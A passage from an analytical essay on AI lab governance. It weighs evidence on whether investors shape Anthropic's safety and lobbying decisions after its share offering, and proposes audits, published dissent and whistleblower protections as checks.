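| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
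| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders decide by majority how to cast their 50.1% of the votes. If there is no majority, those votes split in the same proportions as the public's, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Their control ends once the founders' company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Each founder has promised to give away 80% of their shares, but doing so won't end their control. Public shareholders would gain a real say in choosing the other three directors only after the founders lost control.

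The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic asked existing shareholders to approve the founders' voting control. Investors who controlled the company would be unlikely to give up their votes when it most wants their cooperation, so the evidence on voting points away from investor influence.

According to NPR, abolishing the trust now requires the agreement of all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders, so outside investors can't do it alone. But Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a very advanced model for more tests, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee". Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

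The people best placed to remove the safeguard therefore include some with the most to gain from a high share price, but also most of the company's safety researchers, who might refuse. A requirement that all seven founders agree is a serious obstacle, since a single dissenter could save the trust. If the trust did fail, the cause would be insiders' financial interests and perhaps their confidence in their own judgement, and outside investors would at most encourage them.

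Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, calls the structure one of the most interesting governance experiments he has seen and "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character. He found no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. The founders helped choose the first trustees, which he thinks could either protect the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

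Amodei promised on the day of the offering that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure. Two weeks of trading is too short a period to test that promise. Tallarita expects the share price to react when a safety decision hurts profits, which will give shareholders a reason to complain. Every employee with shares can now look up the cost of such a decision, which before November appeared in private estimates.

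### The memo on Gulf money

In 2024 Anthropic ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer for the Anthropic shares that the bankrupt exchange FTX was selling. By July 2025 it was seeking investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Amodei explained the change in a leaked memo to staff. He expected accusations of hypocrisy because he had written the year before that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

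In the memo, Amodei wrote that the implicit promise of money in future rounds could give Gulf investors "some soft power" and make it harder to resist their other requests. He worried that raising the largest sums might require concessions. He proposed that Anthropic find out how much it could raise without making any, probably still many billions, and then "hold firm if they ask". Qatar's sovereign fund took part in a funding round that September, and an Emirati fund joined another in February 2026.

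Competition explains well enough why Anthropic sought Gulf capital. Amodei argued that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it, and Anthropic's rivals were already raising it. A donor-funded lab that ran out of donors would have faced the same temptation. But his description of investors' soft power is good evidence that needing another funding round can influence a lab, because he had every reason to play that influence down. He was describing a risk, though, not a favour Anthropic had granted.

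A favour that a lab did for an investor after taking its money would be stronger evidence of influence. Gulf governments want advanced American chips, and Anthropic has long argued for strict controls on chip exports. If Anthropic softened its position on exports to the Gulf but not to other countries, competition would not explain the change well.

### Lobbying in both directions

Anthropic's conduct on California's SB 1047 in 2024 fits quite well with one critic's prediction, described earlier, that labs would support regulation in principle but resist particular bills. The bill would have let the state act against a developer with inadequate safety plans before a disaster. Anthropic asked legislators to remove that power and drop a proposed new agency. After amendments, Amodei told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without clearly endorsing it. The governor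 vetoed the bill, which OpenAI had opposed outright.

Most of Anthropic's objections would have made sense for any developer. Even a lab with no shareholders has reasons to oppose letting officials fine it before anything has gone wrong. But one provision would have required cloud companies to check who was renting very large amounts of computing power, a burden that would have fallen mainly on companies such as Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Another critic, who has published a long case against Anthropic, argues that it opposed these checks because of Amazon's interests.

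If so, this is a small but fairly clear example of investor influence, since Anthropic itself had little to gain. But the evidence is one critic's account, and Anthropic might have thought the checks were badly designed. The emails between the two companies would settle the question.

The same critic accuses Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, of falsely suggesting that New York's RAISE Act could hurt small companies, when the bill covered only the largest developers. Such a suggestion looks like ordinary corporate lobbying. It would have helped Anthropic whoever owned the shares, so it isn't evidence that investors or the founders' ideals were behind it.

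Anthropic has also lobbied for regulation. It supported SB 53 in California, opposed a proposed federal ban on state AI laws in 2025, and in February 2026 gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns shares in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the main funders of a much larger group on the other side. Investors as a class are very unlikely to have wanted Anthropic to spend money this way.

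The cost was modest for a company of Anthropic's size, and SB 53 mostly required things it already did. Rules that bind every developer also protect a careful lab from being undercut. Anthropic's support for regulation is therefore decent evidence against the claim that investors dictate its policy, but not against the milder claim that it backs only laws that do little harm to its business. Andreessen Horowitz's spending shows that investors who want weaker laws can lobby for them directly, without persuading a lab to do it.

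### What the refusals cost

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies, wherever they were based. An executive estimated the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which would have been several per cent of its revenue that year. Anthropic also lost the Pentagon's business because it refused to drop limits on military use. It held back its first chatbot in 2022 and, later, its Mythos model.

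An investor interested only in the next year's revenue would have opposed all of these refusals. They happened anyway, so investors don't control every important decision. Yet each refusal has another possible explanation. Cutting off Chinese-owned companies also keeps a good model away from competitors, and the fight with the Pentagon won Anthropic admirers among customers and recruits. The 2022 delay is the hardest to explain commercially, since it gave OpenAI the lead and brought Anthropic little publicity at the time. But the company was small then, and several of its investors cared about safety.

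Some of Anthropic's early investors believed that it wouldn't push the frontier, but it did, which is evidence that investors don't always get their way. Either their stakes were too small to matter, or investors have influence mainly when they want what competition already rewards. Anthropic began pushing the frontier after Amazon and Google had invested and after ChatGPT had started a commercial race, so the timing fits investor influence and competition equally well.

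None of the refusals involved giving up a place at the frontier. The most important decision that could is whether to use AI to build better AI, and protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters called for a ban on this on the day of the offering. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making it the core of the business plan, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concludes that the company will accept outside evaluators even if other labs don't, but won't slow down unless the industry does.

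That isn't easy to reconcile with Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary. Anthropic cites competition as its reason, and there is no good evidence that investors imposed the plan. But people have now bought shares based on the plan. The company's owners therefore expect it to be carried out, and abandoning it would be harder than it was before the sale.

OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026 was short enough for investors to forgive easily. Neither company has yet had to choose between a long pause and its next funding round, which is the decision critics care about most.

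### Checks that would make the question answerable

An outside auditor could settle much of the question of investors' influence with existing documents. The auditor would need the unredacted financing contracts, the board's minutes and a dated list of every release decision in which the safety evidence was ambiguous. The contracts would show which delays would have cost the lab money, and when.

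Suppose the list had 40 ambiguous decisions, half of them made in the two months before a funding round or revenue deadline, and the lab went ahead in 16 of those 20 but only 8 of the other 20. A gap that large in that direction would appear about 1% of the time if the 24 approvals were spread at random, so luck would be a poor explanation. The auditor could then check whether approvals also rose just after rivals' launches. Leniency before funding rounds would probably be a response to investors, while leniency just after a rival's launch would probably be a response to competition. Funding rounds and launches often come close together, so 40 decisions might not be enough to separate the two influences, but even a rough comparison would be better than guessing at motives.

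The lab shouldn't choose or pay the auditor, and the auditor should be free to publish without the lab's permission, except for details that would help someone steal a model or build a weapon.

Publishing dissent would be easier. When safety staff disagree with a decision to release a model, the lab could print their reasons beside its own, anonymously if they prefer. Courts similarly publish minority opinions, and dissenters write more carefully when they know others will read them. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei, the company's president, writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take its progress on faith. The report ends with a commentary by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the trust could use each year to list the decisions on which it disagreed with management. An empty list would also be informative, especially in a year when outside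 reviewers had found serious problems.

Exit conditions would have to bind the lab when breaking them was most profitable. OpenAI's agreement with California is a partial model, because the state is a party and the company can't rewrite it alone. The agreement gives a committee the power to stop a release but doesn't specify when the committee must use it. At Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky could give the trust his private note on when a unilateral pause might be right, with an instruction to publish it if the company passed one of the points the note describes.

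Financing contracts should also allow for safety pauses. A lender could agree to postpone revenue targets and charge no penalty rate while a lab pauses because an independent body has found its safeguards inadequate. Investors who say they support the mission would lose little by signing such a clause unless a pause happened. If they refused, the public would have evidence about their commitment to the mission that a share register can't provide.

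Staff need protection because they are usually the first to know about problems at a lab. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to agree never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after a public outcry. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, and dropped them the same year. Investors may not have asked for either policy, since any company would rather its former employees didn't criticise it, but the risk of losing shares made OpenAI's threat much stronger than a legal warning alone.

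SB 53 now protects some employees in California who report catastrophic risks, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage them. An engineer who noticed that managers had shortened a test before a funding round might not qualify. Wider protection would cover anyone who reports a safety problem to a regulator, the board or an outside evaluator, and would bar labs from retaliating by cancelling that person's earned shares or blocking their sale. Rijo found that Anthropic's employees also lose their special voting shares if they join a competitor. Those shares have no cash value, but a researcher who leaves for a rival she considers safer loses her say in whether the trust survives.
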